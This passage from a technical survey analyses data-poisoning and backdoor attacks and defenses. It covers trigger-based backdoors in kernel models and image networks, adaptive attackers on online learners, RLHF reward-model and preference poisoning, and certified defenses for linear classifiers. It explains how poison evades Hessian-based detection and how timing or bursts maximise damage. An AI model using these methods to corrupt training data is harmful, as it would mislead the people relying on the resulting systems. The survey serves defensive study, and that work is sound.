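where $K$ is the table of similarities between training inputs and $y$ lists their labels.

Suppose the attacker places $m$ poisoned points at the same location $\zeta$ with the same label $y$. Write $k=k(\zeta,\zeta)$ for their similarity to one another, and suppose for now that honest points have no influence there. By symmetry the poisoned points all have the same coefficient $c$, which must satisfy $n\lambda c+kmc=y$. Hence $c=y/(n\lambda+km)$. If a triggered test input $x_0$ has similarity $k_0$ to the cluster, the poison shifts its prediction by

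$$\Delta f=k_0\,mc=\frac{k_0\,y\,m}{n\lambda+km}.$$

The slope of the prediction at $x_0$ comes from differentiating $k(x_0,\zeta)$ with respect to $x_0$. Its square is

$$\|\nabla_x f\|^2=R\,(\Delta f)^2,\qquad R=\frac{\|\nabla_x k(x_0,\zeta)\|^2}{k_0^2}.$$

This is the largest eigenvalue of $\nabla_xf\,\nabla_xf^\top$, the first part of the input Hessian for squared loss. Granziol calls it a curvature spike. With $n\lambda=10$, $y=1$ and $k=k_0=1$, the numbers are as follows.

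| Poisoned points $m$ | Shift in prediction | Curvature spike divided by $R$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.008 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.83 |

At $m=1$, the shift has reached a tenth of its final size, and the spike has reached less than a hundredth of its own. The shift depends on $m$ and $n\lambda$ only through their ratio, so an attacker can cancel the effect of a doubled penalty by doubling the number of poisoned points. For fixed $\lambda$, reaching half of the maximum shift takes $n\lambda/k$ poisoned points, which is a constant share of the dataset. If the learner lowers $\lambda$ in proportion to $1/n$ as its dataset grows, the number needed stays constant.

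The assumption about honest points does a lot of work here. A stop sign with a sticker resembles other stop signs, whose labels are correct. Suppose 10 poisoned points have the label $+1$, 100 honest points at another location have the label $-1$, and the similarity between the two groups is $s$. The two coefficients then satisfy

$$20\,c_p+100s\,c_h=1,\qquad 10s\,c_p+110\,c_h=-1 .$$

The prediction at the poisoned location is 0.5 when $s=0$, as before. It falls to 0.18 when $s=0.5$ and to $-0.44$ when $s=0.9$, where the honest points outweigh the poisoned ones. The backdoor works only if the kernel treats a triggered input as very different from the same input without the trigger.

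### The near-clone case

The factor $R$ determines how visible the poison is. For a linear kernel, $k(x,x')=x^\top x'$, $R$ equals $\|\zeta\|^2/(x_0^\top\zeta)^2$, which is 1 if $x_0=\zeta$ and the inputs have length 1. A shift of 0.5 then always comes with a spike of 0.25. A linear model can respond to a trigger only through a slope in the trigger's direction, and that slope is present at every input. Parts of the trigger also have an effect. In Granziol and Flynn's regression on MNIST, one pixel of a four-pixel trigger changed the prediction to the attacker's class for 12.7% of images, two pixels for 48%, three for 88% and all four for 98%.

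An exponential kernel behaves differently. It is

$$k(x,x')=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x-x'\|^2}{2\ell^2}\right),$$

where the length scale $\ell$ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. If $r$ is the distance between $x_0$ and the poisoned cluster, then $R=r^2/\ell^4$. The poison creates a smooth bump in the prediction, centred on the cluster, and the top of a bump is flat. When $r$ is much smaller than $\ell$, the triggered input is a near-clone of the poisoned points and sits close to the top. With $m=100$, $n\lambda=10$ and $\ell=1$, moving $x_0$ from $r=1$ to $r=0.1$ raises the shift from 0.55 to 0.90 and reduces the spike from 0.30 to 0.008. At $r=0.01$ the spike is below 0.0001.

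Granziol concludes that such attacks are provably undetectable from the spectrum of the input Hessian. The calculation does not go that far, because the full Hessian of the loss is

$$\nabla_x^2\,\tfrac12(f-y)^2=\nabla_xf\,\nabla_xf^\top+(f-y)\nabla_x^2f,$$

and the near-clone result leaves out the second term. At the top of the bump $\nabla_x^2f$ is about $-0.91I$, and the prediction misses the attacker's label by 0.09. The second term is therefore about $0.08I$, ten times the spike at $r=0.1$. It does shrink as the model fits the poison more closely. It also has the same size in every direction, so no eigenvector would point to the trigger. The part of the conclusion that survives is that the input Hessian at a triggered input may not reveal *which* trigger the attacker used.

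Curvature must also exist elsewhere. If adding a trigger of length 0.5 to an image changes the output by 1, the slope must be at least 2 somewhere on the straight line between the clean and triggered images. The near-clone result implies that this steep stretch lies away from the triggered input, so a detector that examined a wider neighbourhood could still find it.

It is less clear whether real networks are in the near-clone regime. Granziol measured last-layer features in a network trained on CIFAR-10 with 1% poison. Without the trigger, the average features of the nine other classes were 5.1 to 6.2 from the centre of the attacker's class. The trigger reduced these distances to between 1.1 and 1.8, which is much closer, but the network has no known length scale to compare them with. The result is also in tension with the theory, because kernel regression describes very wide networks exactly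 only in a limit where training barely changes their features, whereas these images became near-clones because training changed the network's features.

### Penalising the input gradient

Granziol's proposed defence adds a penalty on how steeply the loss changes with the input:

$$\mathbb E\,\ell(w;x,y)+\frac{\kappa}{2}\,\mathbb E\,\|\nabla_x\ell(w;x,y)\|^2 .$$

The penalty is a close relative of adversarial training, which to first order penalises the length of the same gradient. For kernel regression, Granziol replaces the equation for the coefficients with $(K+\lambda I+\kappa G)c=y$, where $G$ is a positive semidefinite matrix built from the kernel's slopes. The effective degrees of freedom,

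$$\mathrm{tr}\big[K(K+\lambda I+\kappa G)^{-1}\big],$$

measure roughly how many independent patterns the model can fit, and they fall as $\kappa$ rises. In a linear model the penalty in this form is the same as a larger ridge penalty.

For exponential kernels, Granziol interprets the penalty as a larger length scale. A larger length scale $\ell$ makes the near-clone condition $r\ll\ell$ easier to meet, not harder as Granziol argues. It can still protect the learner by making triggered inputs more similar to their clean versions, so that the honest labels prevail, as in the example with 100 honest points. This added similarity also makes the model worse at telling apart honest inputs that differ only slightly.

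Granziol calls the resulting trade-off unavoidable and writes that no defence can eliminate poisoning without sacrificing expressive power. The theorem covers only this penalty and not other defences, such as a filter that removes poisoned points. Fewer degrees of freedom also do not always mean lower accuracy on new data, since ridge regularisation reduces them and often improves that accuracy.

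The kernel equation penalises the slope of the *prediction*, while the networks in the experiments train with a penalty on the slope of the *loss*. For squared loss the second is the first multiplied by the prediction error, so it vanishes on any example the model fits perfectly, including a poisoned one. A model with one weight shows what follows. Let a single poisoned example have input 1 and label 1, so that the learner minimises

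$$\tfrac12(w-1)^2+\tfrac{\kappa}{2}\,w^2(w-1)^2 .$$

Both terms are zero at $w=1$, where the poison has taken full effect, so this is the best solution for every $\kappa$. The derivative is $(w-1)\big(1+\kappa w(2w-1)\big)$. For $\kappa$ below 8, gradient descent from $w=0$ reaches $w=1$. Above 8, a barrier appears, and at $\kappa=16$ training stops at $w\approx0.07$. The penalty then works by keeping gradient descent away from the poisoned solution, but a training run that gets past the barrier can still reach it.

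The strongest theoretical claim for the penalty concerns speed. For a direction $v$, let $E_v$ be the average squared slope of the loss along $v$. Granziol states that during training with infinitely small steps $E_v$ never increases, and that

$$E_v(t)\le E_v(0)\,e^{-2\kappa qt}$$

if the slope's sensitivity to the weights, measured by a squared derivative, stays above some $q>0$. Directions aligned with poison would then fade exponentially. But the proof follows only the change in the weights that the penalty causes. It leaves out the change caused by fitting the data, which is what teaches the model the poison in the first place.

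The one-weight model contradicts the theorem as stated. At $w=0$ the slope of the loss is zero, so the bound requires it to stay zero. But the data-fitting term pushes $w$ upward, and $E_v=w^2(w-1)^2$ becomes positive. At $\kappa=16$ the theorem's condition holds up to the stopping point, with $q=0.7$. The proof does establish a force that opposes steep slopes, but whether that force outweighs the pull of the poisoned labels has to be tested by experiment.

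### Experiments on image networks

Granziol trained 110-layer residual networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using an L-shaped trigger. As the poison fraction increased, attack success again rose before the trigger's visibility in the top eigenvector did. In one version of the experiment, with no penalty, the first eigenvector matched the trigger best at 1% poison and the second at 2%, so a defender would need to inspect several eigenvectors. An attack that slightly warped the whole image, which is hard for people to notice, left a visible grid in the top eigenvector at only 0.1% poison.

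Data augmentation, here random crops and flips of the training images, did not stop the attack on its own but helped a good deal in combination with the penalty. These are the results with augmentation and 2% poison:

| $\kappa$ | Accuracy, 90 epochs | Attack success, 90 epochs | Accuracy, 450 epochs | Attack success, 450 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^4$ | 80.85% | 82.10% | 84.19% | 88.18% |
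| $3\times10^4$ | 79.18% | 71.96% | 82.28% | 81.99% |
| $10^5$ | 75.17% | 6.63% | 79.05% | 70.68% |

An epoch is one pass through the training set. Granziol does not name the dataset for these figures, but it is almost certainly CIFAR-10. Granziol and Flynn's networks of the same depth reached 82–89% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and 84% would be implausibly high for this design on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes.

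At 90 epochs, raising $\kappa$ from $10^4$ to $10^5$ nearly eliminates the attack and reduces accuracy by 5.7 percentage points. Most of the drop in attack success comes between $3\times10^4$ and $10^5$, which looks more like a threshold than a steady decline. The table does not support Granziol's claim that combining the penalty with augmentation produces the first known neural networks immune to data poisoning. Even the best result leaves an attack success rate of 6.63%, whereas a clean network with the same accuracy would put about 2.8% of other images in the attacker's class if its errors were spread evenly. With 450 epochs and the same $\kappa$, the attack works on 70.68% of images. The lay summary of *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* for the 2026 ICML conference claims only that the defence suppresses poison with some loss of performance.

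There are at least two possible reasons for the attack's return. Longer training may carry the network past a barrier like the one in the one-weight model. A simpler explanation is that the longer run also contained more varied poison. In these runs the attacker controlled the training pipeline and made a new selection of images to poison in every epoch. After 90 epochs about 84% of the images outside the attacker's class had carried the trigger at least once, and after 450 epochs practically all of them had. An attacker who can only publish data has to choose the poisoned images in advance, and Granziol found that this version of the attack was slightly less successful.

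Granziol also concludes that longer training improves the trade-off between accuracy and safety, and describes the gain in accuracy at $\kappa=10^5$ as about 2%. The table shows a gain of 3.88 percentage points, but attack success also rises by 64 points. It is fairer to compare runs with roughly equal attack success or roughly equal accuracy. At an attack success of 82%, the longer runs are 1.4 points more accurate (82.28% against 80.85%). At an accuracy of 79%, they reduce attack success by 1.3 points (from 71.96% to 70.68%). These gains are small and reported without any measure of variation between runs, and both occur where the attack still succeeds more than 70% of the time. Showing that longer training helps a learner who wants attack success near zero would require 450-epoch runs with $\kappa$ well above $10^5$.

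## Models of an attacker who reacts while the learner trains

In the previous section's models, the attacker prepares its data once and the learner then trains on it. Many deployed systems instead keep learning from new data, such as purchases in an online shop or users' ratings of a chatbot's answers. An attacker who contributes some of this data can watch how the model changes and choose its next example in response. Researchers call such an attacker dynamic or adaptive, as opposed to a static attacker, who poisons a dataset once.

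### Poisoning as a control problem

Control theory studies how to steer a system that changes over time. Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, used it to design adaptive attacks, and Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, used it to limit the damage such attacks can do. The state of the system is the learner's current weights $w_t$, and the attacker's action is the next poisoned point $z$. In the version of Bose and colleagues, the learner receives that point with probability $\varepsilon$ and an honest one otherwise, then updates its weights by a fixed rule. The attacker looks for a policy, meaning a rule for choosing $z$ once it has seen $w_t$, that maximises its average payoff in the long run:

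$$\lim_{T\to\infty}\frac1T\,\mathbb E\sum_{t=1}^{T}a(w_t).$$

The learner moves first in the game by committing to a training rule, including its step size and penalty. The attacker knows the rule and sees the weights at every step. Bose and colleagues concede that assuming this much knowledge may seem unrealistic, but a limit on the damage such an attacker can do also holds for an attacker who knows less.

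The weights never stop moving, because honest points are random and the step size does not shrink. Under a fixed policy, they typically approach a stationary distribution, meaning that the probability of finding them in any given region stops changing. The centre and width of this distribution then matter more than local stability, which concerns a return to one point. *Stationary Behavior of Constant Stepsize SGD Type Algorithms* (2021) describes how the distribution shrinks to a single point as the step size goes to zero.

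### Estimating a mean from a poisoned stream

The learner in the first section averaged a fixed set of measurements. Suppose the measurements now arrive one at a time, and the learner takes a single gradient step on each, with a ridge penalty of strength $\lambda$:

$$w_{t+1}=\big(1-\eta(1+\lambda)\big)w_t+\eta z_t .$$

Honest measurements have mean $\mu$. If the attacker always sends the same value $z$, the expected weight settles at

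$$\frac{\varepsilon z+(1-\varepsilon)\mu}{1+\lambda},$$

and each step multiplies its distance from this point by $1-\eta(1+\lambda)$. With $\mu=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$, the resting points are as follows.

| Attack | No penalty | $\lambda=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| $z=5$ | 1.20 | 1.09 |
| $z=-5$ | 0.70 | 0.64 |

The penalty reduces the error from 0.20 to 0.09 when the attacker pulls the weight up, and increases it from 0.30 to 0.36 when the attacker pulls it down. Shrinkage towards zero opposes the first attack and adds to the second, and an attacker who knows the training rule will choose the second. If the attacker may send any value within distance $r$ of $\mu$, the largest error it can cause in the resting point is

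$$\frac{\varepsilon r+\lambda|\mu|}{1+\lambda}.$$

This falls as $\lambda$ rises only if $|\mu|<\varepsilon r$, meaning the true mean is closer to zero than the shift the attacker can produce. A penalty that pulled the weight towards a trusted earlier estimate, rather than towards zero, would weaken both attacks.

The weight also fluctuates around its resting point. Without a penalty, the variance of these fluctuations is $\eta/(2-\eta)$ times the variance of the incoming values. If honest measurements have variance 1 and the attacker sends $z=5$, the standard deviation is 0.30 at $\eta=0.1$ and 0.09 at $\eta=0.01$. At the larger step size, ordinary fluctuations exceed the 0.20 shift that the attack causes.

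### What an attacker gains by reacting

An adaptive attacker can exploit fluctuations in the weight. If it wants a large squared error and honest measurements are spread symmetrically around $\mu$, its best policy is to push the weight further from $\mu$. With a small step size, the weight rarely crosses $\mu$, so this attacker sends the same value nearly every time and gains little over an attacker that never observes the weight.

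Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti (2023), in *Attacks on Online Learners*, found the same dependence on noise in a model where the attacker changes labels. The learner fits a linear function to a stream whose clean labels come from weights $w_c$, and the attacker wants it to learn other weights $w^\dagger$. The attacker moves each label a fraction $a$ of the way towards the label that $w^\dagger$ would give. With very large batches the noise averages out, and the learner ends a fraction $a$ of the way to $w^\dagger$. In suitable units, the attacker then pays $\tfrac12(1-a)^2$ for missing its target and $\tfrac{c}{2}a^2$ for changing labels. The total is smallest at

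$$a=\frac{1}{1+c},$$

so the best long-run attack is constant, and watching the learner adds nothing.

If the attacker wants every label reversed, then $w^\dagger=-w_c$ and the learner's weights become $(1-2a)w_c$, which change sign at $a=\tfrac12$, or equivalently $c=1$. As the penalty $c$ for changing labels falls, the weights change smoothly, but accuracy stays at 100% until $c=1$ and then drops to zero. When the attacker controls only a share $\varepsilon$ of each large batch, accuracy drops to zero at $c=\varepsilon$, so with 5% of the data, the penalty must be one-twentieth as large.

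With small batches, the attacker can adjust to the particular examples in each one. For an attacker that looks one step ahead, the average weights travel a fraction

$$\Big(1+\frac{P}{P+2}\,c\Big)^{-1}$$

of the way to the target, where $P$ is the batch size. At $c=1$ this is 0.55 for batches of ten and 0.75 for single examples. In simulations, constant attacks cost the attacker the most overall, and the one-step attacker did almost as well as one that knew the entire stream. Margiotta and colleagues also saw accuracy collapse at a critical attack strength in image classifiers, including two large networks whose last layer alone kept learning.

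Zhang and colleagues found that an attacker does badly if it considers only the current step. In their toy problem, a learner tracks the centres of two clusters at $-1$ and $1$, and the attacker wants to drive its estimates to $-3$ and $3$. The attacker's total cost over 500 steps was 3,643 if it did nothing and 3,372 if it minimised each step's cost separately. It was 1,265 if the attacker planned 100 steps ahead, using past data to simulate the future, and 1,267 if it used a policy trained by reinforcement learning. These last two attackers changed the data heavily at first, at high cost, and then needed only small changes to hold the estimates in place.

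The two results conflict less than they appear to, because the one-step attackers differ. Margiotta and colleagues' attacker gives the next step extra importance, roughly in proportion to how long the learner remembers an example. Zhang and colleagues include no such factor. In their logistic-regression tests, the quantity that the one-step attacker minimises depends on weights that the current poisoned point has not yet affected, so the attacker has no reason to alter anything. The plain gradient in the first section was zero for a similar reason.

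An attacker that knew all the future data in advance achieved a cost of 1,256 in the toy problem, less than 1% below the planner's. This attacker doesn't need to react, because the learner's updates are deterministic once the data are known, so the attacker can compute the whole sequence of poisoned points before training begins. Reacting helps an attacker make up for not knowing the future data.

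Bose and colleagues cite work by Zhang and colleagues, and Wang and Chaudhuri's *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (2018), as showing that dynamic attackers can be significantly more powerful than static ones. Wang and Chaudhuri streamed 400 examples through a logistic-regression learner and let the attacker alter a limited number of them. Attacks that took account of an example's position in the stream usually did more damage than attacks that ignored it. But the attacker knew the whole stream from the start, so these experiments demonstrate the value of timing rather than of reacting to the learner.

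The best positions in the data stream to attack depended on how long each example kept influencing the model. When only the final model mattered and the step size was constant or decayed slowly, the strongest attacks altered examples near the end of the stream. When the step size decayed quickly, they altered examples near the beginning, and the learner was most vulnerable. Wang and Chaudhuri suggest that such models depend too heavily on a few early points. They recommend averaging the weights over many steps but did not test this.

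The timing of poisoned data can matter far more than whether the attacker reacts to the learner. In the mean example, let $\eta=0.1$ and let the attacker control 20 of 400 measurements, or 5%. Values of $z=5$ shift the expected weight by about 0.2 if the attacker spreads them evenly, but by $4(1-0.9^{20})\approx3.5$ if it sends them one after another at the end. A learner that forgets quickly recovers quickly from old poison, but a short burst can move its weight most of the way to the attacker's value.

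### A bound on every adaptive attacker

Bose and colleagues compute a certificate, an upper limit on the average payoff of any adaptive attacker, because testing individual attacks cannot establish that a learner is safe from all of them. They start from the long-run joint distribution of the weights and the attacker's choices. The average payoff is linear in this distribution, and so is the requirement that one more update leave the distribution of weights unchanged. Finding the worst attack is therefore a linear program with infinitely many variables.

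Its dual gives a limit that is easier to compute. For any function $h$ of the weights,

$$\text{average payoff}\;\le\;\sup_{w,\,z}\Big\{a(w)+\mathbb E\big[h(w')\mid w,z\big]-h(w)\Big\},$$

where $w'$ stands for the weights after the next update. To see why, add the change in $h$ to the payoff at each step. Over $T$ steps these changes sum to $h(w_T)-h(w_0)$, which vanishes after division by $T$ as long as $h$ stays bounded. The long-run average is therefore the same as before, and an average cannot exceed the largest value of what it averages. Every $h$ gives a valid limit, and a better choice of $h$ gives a tighter one. Under a technical condition called strong duality, the best $h$ gives the exact damage of the worst attack.

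Bose and colleagues restrict $h$ to quadratic functions. For the one-dimensional mean without a ridge penalty, take $h(w)=A(w-\mu)^2$, let $s^2$ be the variance of honest measurements, and let the attacker's payoff be the squared error. Maximising over the weight and the attacker's value, then choosing the best $A$, gives the limit

$$\Big(p+\sqrt{p^2+q}\Big)^2,\qquad p=\frac{(1-\eta)\varepsilon r}{2-\eta},\qquad q=\frac{\eta\big(\varepsilon r^2+(1-\varepsilon)s^2\big)}{2-\eta}.$$

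The table compares it with the mean squared error from a constant attack at $z=5$, for $\mu=1$, $s^2=1$, $\varepsilon=0.05$ and $r=4$.

| $\eta$ | No attack | Constant attack | Limit for any attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.053 | 0.130 | 0.170 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.049 | 0.056 |
| 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.041 | 0.042 |

The error under the best adaptive attack lies between the values in the last two columns, so reacting can add at most 31% to the error at $\eta=0.1$ and 2% at $\eta=0.001$. The certificate is nearly exact for small steps. However, smaller steps cannot reduce the error below $(\varepsilon r)^2=0.04$, and they slow the learner, which needs about 700 measurements at $\eta=0.001$ to halve its distance from the resting point.

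These limits apply when poison arrives at random, with probability $\varepsilon$ at every step. They do not cover the burst of 20 poisoned values in a row. They also concern a long-run average, so they do not limit the damage at a moment the attacker chooses.

### Choosing noise and regularisation

A learner can also use the certificate to select its training rule. Bose and colleagues choose the rule that minimises the sum of the loss without an attack and a chosen multiple of the certificate, averaged over datasets that resemble the one the learner will face. In mean estimation, they tune the random noise, with covariance $S$, that the learner adds to each update.

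They tested this in 20 dimensions, tuning the noise on 10 randomly drawn distributions and measuring the error on 50 others. They report that learners with tuned noise did significantly better under attack than learners without it, and show the results as curves rather than numbers.

The paper's formula does not explain this result. The noise enters the certificate only through a term that is zero when $S=0$ and positive otherwise, and it also raises the loss without an attack. Minimising the sum should therefore lead the learner to add no noise. Noise also cannot reduce the damage from the best attacker in this problem, because the update is linear, and independent fluctuations with mean zero only increase the expected squared error. One possible explanation is that the simulated attacker did not find its best reply.

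The published derivation has two further errors. A wrong sign makes one condition of the theorem impossible to satisfy, but changing the sign fixes this. A lemma gives the covariance of the weights when there is no attack as $\eta^2S$, which would mean that a learner without added noise ends up with no error. The correct value is $\eta(\Sigma+S)/(2-\eta)$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the honest data.

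### Certificates for linear classifiers

For classification, the tuned quantities are the step size $\eta$ and the ridge penalty $\lambda$. Each input $x$ has a label $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$, and $z=yx$ is their product. The inputs are scaled so that $\|z\|\le1$. The learner uses the hinge loss $\max(0,1-w^\top z)$, which is zero when the margin $w^\top z$ is at least 1. Each gradient step multiplies the weights $w$ by $1-\lambda\eta$ and adds $\eta z$ if the margin is below 1.

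This certificate requires the ridge penalty. If $\|w\|\le1/\lambda$ before a step, then $\|w\|$ is at most $(1-\lambda\eta)/\lambda+\eta=1/\lambda$ after it. No attacker can make the norm exceed $1/\lambda$, so the hinge loss cannot exceed $1+1/\lambda$. This limit is about 18 at $\lambda=0.06$ and 334 at $\lambda=0.003$, the two ends of the range that Bose and colleagues tried. A certificate is informative only if it is well below this limit.

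They again use a quadratic $h$ to get a tighter limit, but the maximisation is now harder because each honest example either moves the weights or does not. They replace each of these yes-or-no variables with a number between 0 and 1, and replace products of unknowns with linear inequalities. Each replacement can loosen the limit. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) certifies gradient training in a different way, and its certificates are also valid but may be looser than necessary.

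In the proof for classifiers, certain variables stand for products involving the weights, and they can be negative because weights can be negative. The appendix relaxes a condition as if they could not be, so a limit computed with the relaxed condition could be too low. The theorem in the main text uses the stricter condition.

Bose and colleagues tested the method on pairs of classes from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, with 1% to 5% poison. A pretrained network turned each image into features, which they reduced to 30 dimensions before training the linear classifier. They chose the step size and penalty for telling 1 from 7 by using other pairs of digits, such as 4 and 9. They ran three kinds of attack: one large gradient step on the poisoned point, several small steps, and label flips. The loss under the strongest of these always stayed below the certificate.

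This agreement is weak evidence that the certificates are tight, because none of the three attackers plans ahead. Planning helped substantially in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, so a gap between attack and certificate could come from a weak attack or a loose certificate.

The dual inequality holds for any update rule, but Bose and colleagues can compute it only for mean estimation and linear classifiers, though they sketch an extension to more than two classes. For a neural network, the learner would have to maximise a non-convex function over all possible weights. Bose and colleagues describe their framework as the first general one for certifying learners against dynamic attackers. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (2019) earlier analysed when particular defences work in the online setting.

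Other guarantees cover more learners but weaker attackers. In *Robust Stochastic Optimization via Gradient Quantile Clipping* (Merad and Gaïffas, 2023), the learner shortens any gradient that is unusually long compared with the others. With a constant step size and a strongly convex loss, the weights provably converge to a concentrated distribution despite a fraction of outliers. For non-convex losses, the distribution concentrates where the gradient is small. The outliers follow a model similar to Huber contamination, in which bad points come from a fixed distribution, so the result does not directly apply to an attacker who adjusts each point to the current weights.

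### Learning from human feedback

Bose and colleagues' main motivation is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers adjust a language model using people's judgements of its answers. They applied the certificate to one component, the reward model, which predicts how highly people will rate an answer. Their reward model was linear and used 30 features that a pretrained language model extracted from HelpSteer, a public collection of rated answers. Certificates and attacks both indicated that a poor choice of step size and penalty left the reward model vulnerable. The experiments replay an existing dataset as a stream and do not include the language model that would learn from the rewards and produce the next answers for people to rate.

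Research on attackers who react during RLHF is still scarce. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites six works on poisoning a fixed set of preferences but only one, by Yang and colleagues (2025), on attacking preferences as they arrive. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) credits the same work with a defence for the online case.

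Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, study a setting closer to a deployed service. They found that a single user with no special access, using only prompts and votes on the answers, can make a language model adopt false factual claims once it is trained on that feedback. If the provider retrains periodically, such a user could see the effect and adjust. Hillel and colleagues prepared the feedback in advance, with 10% of it poisoned in their main tests, so their experiments measure only what a static attacker can do.

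## Computed attacks on linear and logistic models

An attacker who knows the learner's clean data and training rule can compute the poisoned data before training begins. This problem is easiest to state when the learner's loss is convex and includes a ridge penalty, because exactly one set of weights then minimises the loss and the attacker doesn't have to guess which solution training will find. Researchers can then write the problem down exactly, bound the damage an attack can do, and search for the worst attack.

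### From two levels to one

Logistic regression gives an input $x$ the probability $m=1/(1+e^{-w^\top x})$ of having label 1 rather than 0. The loss on one example is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. With $n$ honest and $q$ poisoned examples, the learner minimises

$$F(w)=\sum_{i=1}^{n+q}\ell(w;x_i,y_i)+\lambda\|w\|^2 .$$

Each example contributes $(m_i-y_i)x_i$ to the gradient and $m_i(1-m_i)x_ix_i^\top$ to the Hessian. The second of these is never negative in any direction, and the penalty adds $2\lambda$ in every direction, so the curvature of $F$ is at least $2\lambda$ everywhere. Such a function has a single minimum, and its gradient is zero there and nowhere else. "The weights that minimise $F$" and "the weights at which the gradient of $F$ is zero" are therefore the same weights, and the bilevel problem becomes

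$$\max_{D_p,\,w}\;\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{clean}}\ell(w;x_i,y_i)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{i=1}^{n+q}(m_i-y_i)x_i+2\lambda w=0 .$$

The attacker's problem now includes the weights as variables along with the data, but only the weights that training would return satisfy the equation. This replacement would be wrong for a neural network, because the gradient is also zero at saddle points and poor local minima, and the attacker could therefore choose weights that training would never reach.

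The single-level problem is still hard because the unknown inputs and weights multiply each other in the equation. The set of permitted input-weight pairs is therefore not convex, and a gradient search can stop at an attack that is only locally optimal.

### How far a poisoned input can move the weights

Suppose the attacker moves one poisoned input $x_p$ slightly. The weights respond by minus the inverse Hessian times the cross-derivative, as in the total gradient. The inverse Hessian stretches a vector by at most one over the smallest curvature, which gives a bound on the attacker's leverage:

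$$\Big\|\frac{dw^*}{dx_p}\Big\|\;\le\;\frac{\|\nabla^2_{wx_p}\ell\|}{\text{smallest curvature of }F}\;\le\;\frac{\|\nabla^2_{wx_p}\ell\|}{2\lambda}.$$

For logistic regression the cross-derivative is $(m-y)I+m(1-m)\,x_pw^\top$, whose norm is at most $|m-y|+m(1-m)\|x_p\|\|w\|$. Both terms are close to zero for a point that the model already fits confidently. For a point that the model gets confidently wrong, the first term is close to one, so false labels give the attacker more influence.

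A similar bound covers the addition of whole points. Let $w_c$ be the weights fitted to clean data and $w_p$ the weights fitted after poisoning. At $w_c$ the clean part of the gradient is zero, so only the poisoned points contribute. Between $w_c$ and $w_p$ the gradient must change by at least $2\lambda$ times the distance, hence

$$\|w_p-w_c\|\le\frac{1}{2\lambda}\Big\|\sum_{k\,\in\,\text{poison}}\nabla_w\ell(w_c;x_k,y_k)\Big\| .$$

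Both bounds limit how far the weights move, and both shrink as $\lambda$ grows. A small change in the weights can still do more harm than a large one, so the bounds do not show that ridge regularisation is a defence. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, warn that more regularisation can make a learner more susceptible, because it becomes less able to fit the few poisoned points.

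In an example with two features, the honest inputs are $(1,0)$ with label $+1$ and $(-1,0)$ with label $-1$, in equal numbers, and the learner fits a linear classifier with the hinge loss and no constant term. The attacker adds poisoned points equal to 3% of the honest data, all at $(40,10)$ with label $-1$. The learner minimises the average loss on the honest data, plus 0.03 times the loss at the poisoned point, plus $\lambda\|w\|^2$.

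| $\lambda$ | Weights on clean data | Weights after poisoning | Distance moved | Honest points classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (1, 0) | (0.035, −0.241) | 0.99 | all |
| 2 | (0.25, 0) | (−0.009, −0.065) | 0.27 | none |

With the weaker penalty, the learner fits the poisoned point mostly through the second feature, which is zero for honest points, and the first weight stays positive. The stronger penalty keeps the second weight small, so the learner fits the poisoned point partly by reversing the sign of the first weight, which misclassifies every honest point. The sign changes at $\lambda=1.25$. Without poison, the learner classifies every point correctly at any $\lambda$.

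The point $(40,10)$ is an obvious outlier here, and almost any filter would remove it. In data with thousands of features, where the classes lie close together compared with the spread of the inputs, a point can do harm without standing out as much.

### A damage bound from repeated play

One can also bound the damage itself. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, by Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, does this by having a learner play against the worst permitted point, round after round. Let $\mathcal F$ be the set of points that the learner's filter lets through, and let the attacker add $\varepsilon n$ of them to $n$ clean examples. For any weights $w$, define

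$$U(w)=\frac1n L_c(w)+\varepsilon\max_{(x,y)\in\mathcal F}\ell(w;x,y),$$

where $L_c$ is the total loss on clean data. Whatever the attacker adds, the learner could have settled for these weights and suffered at most $U(w)$. The smallest training loss on the poisoned data therefore never exceeds $U(w)$, and neither does the clean part of that loss, since losses are not negative.

The algorithm searches for weights that make $U$ small. In round $t$ it finds the permitted point with the highest loss under the current weights $w_t$, then takes a gradient step on the clean loss plus $\varepsilon$ times the loss on that point. After $\varepsilon n$ rounds it returns the lowest value of $U$ found, which is the damage bound, and the list of points, which is a candidate attack.

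The gap between the two is at most the learner's average regret. Write $f_t(w)$ for the clean loss plus $\varepsilon$ times the loss on round $t$'s point. Since that point was the worst one, $f_t(w_t)=U(w_t)$. The best fixed weights in hindsight minimise the average of the $f_t$, and this average is exactly the training loss on the clean data plus the whole list. Hence

$$\text{lowest }U-\text{training loss under the candidate attack}\;\le\;\frac{\text{regret}}{\varepsilon n}.$$

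The average regret of gradient methods for convex losses falls at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of rounds, so on a large dataset the attack nearly achieves the bound. The argument holds for any inputs, even discrete ones, as long as the loss is convex in the weights.

The bound and the candidate attack agree on the *training* loss, though, which can differ greatly from the damage to the clean data. Suppose the clean measurements all equal 0, the loss is $\tfrac12(z-w)^2$, the attacker may choose values between $-1$ and $1$, and $\varepsilon=0.1$. The minimum of $U$ is 0.05, at $w=0$. The worst point is $-1$ when $w$ is positive and $1$ when it is negative, so the candidate attack mixes the two. Retraining on an even mixture gives $w=0$ and a training loss of 0.05, which matches the bound, but the clean loss stays at 0. The most harmful attack puts every poisoned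 point at 1, which moves the weight to 0.091 and raises the clean loss to 0.004, about a twelfth of the bound.

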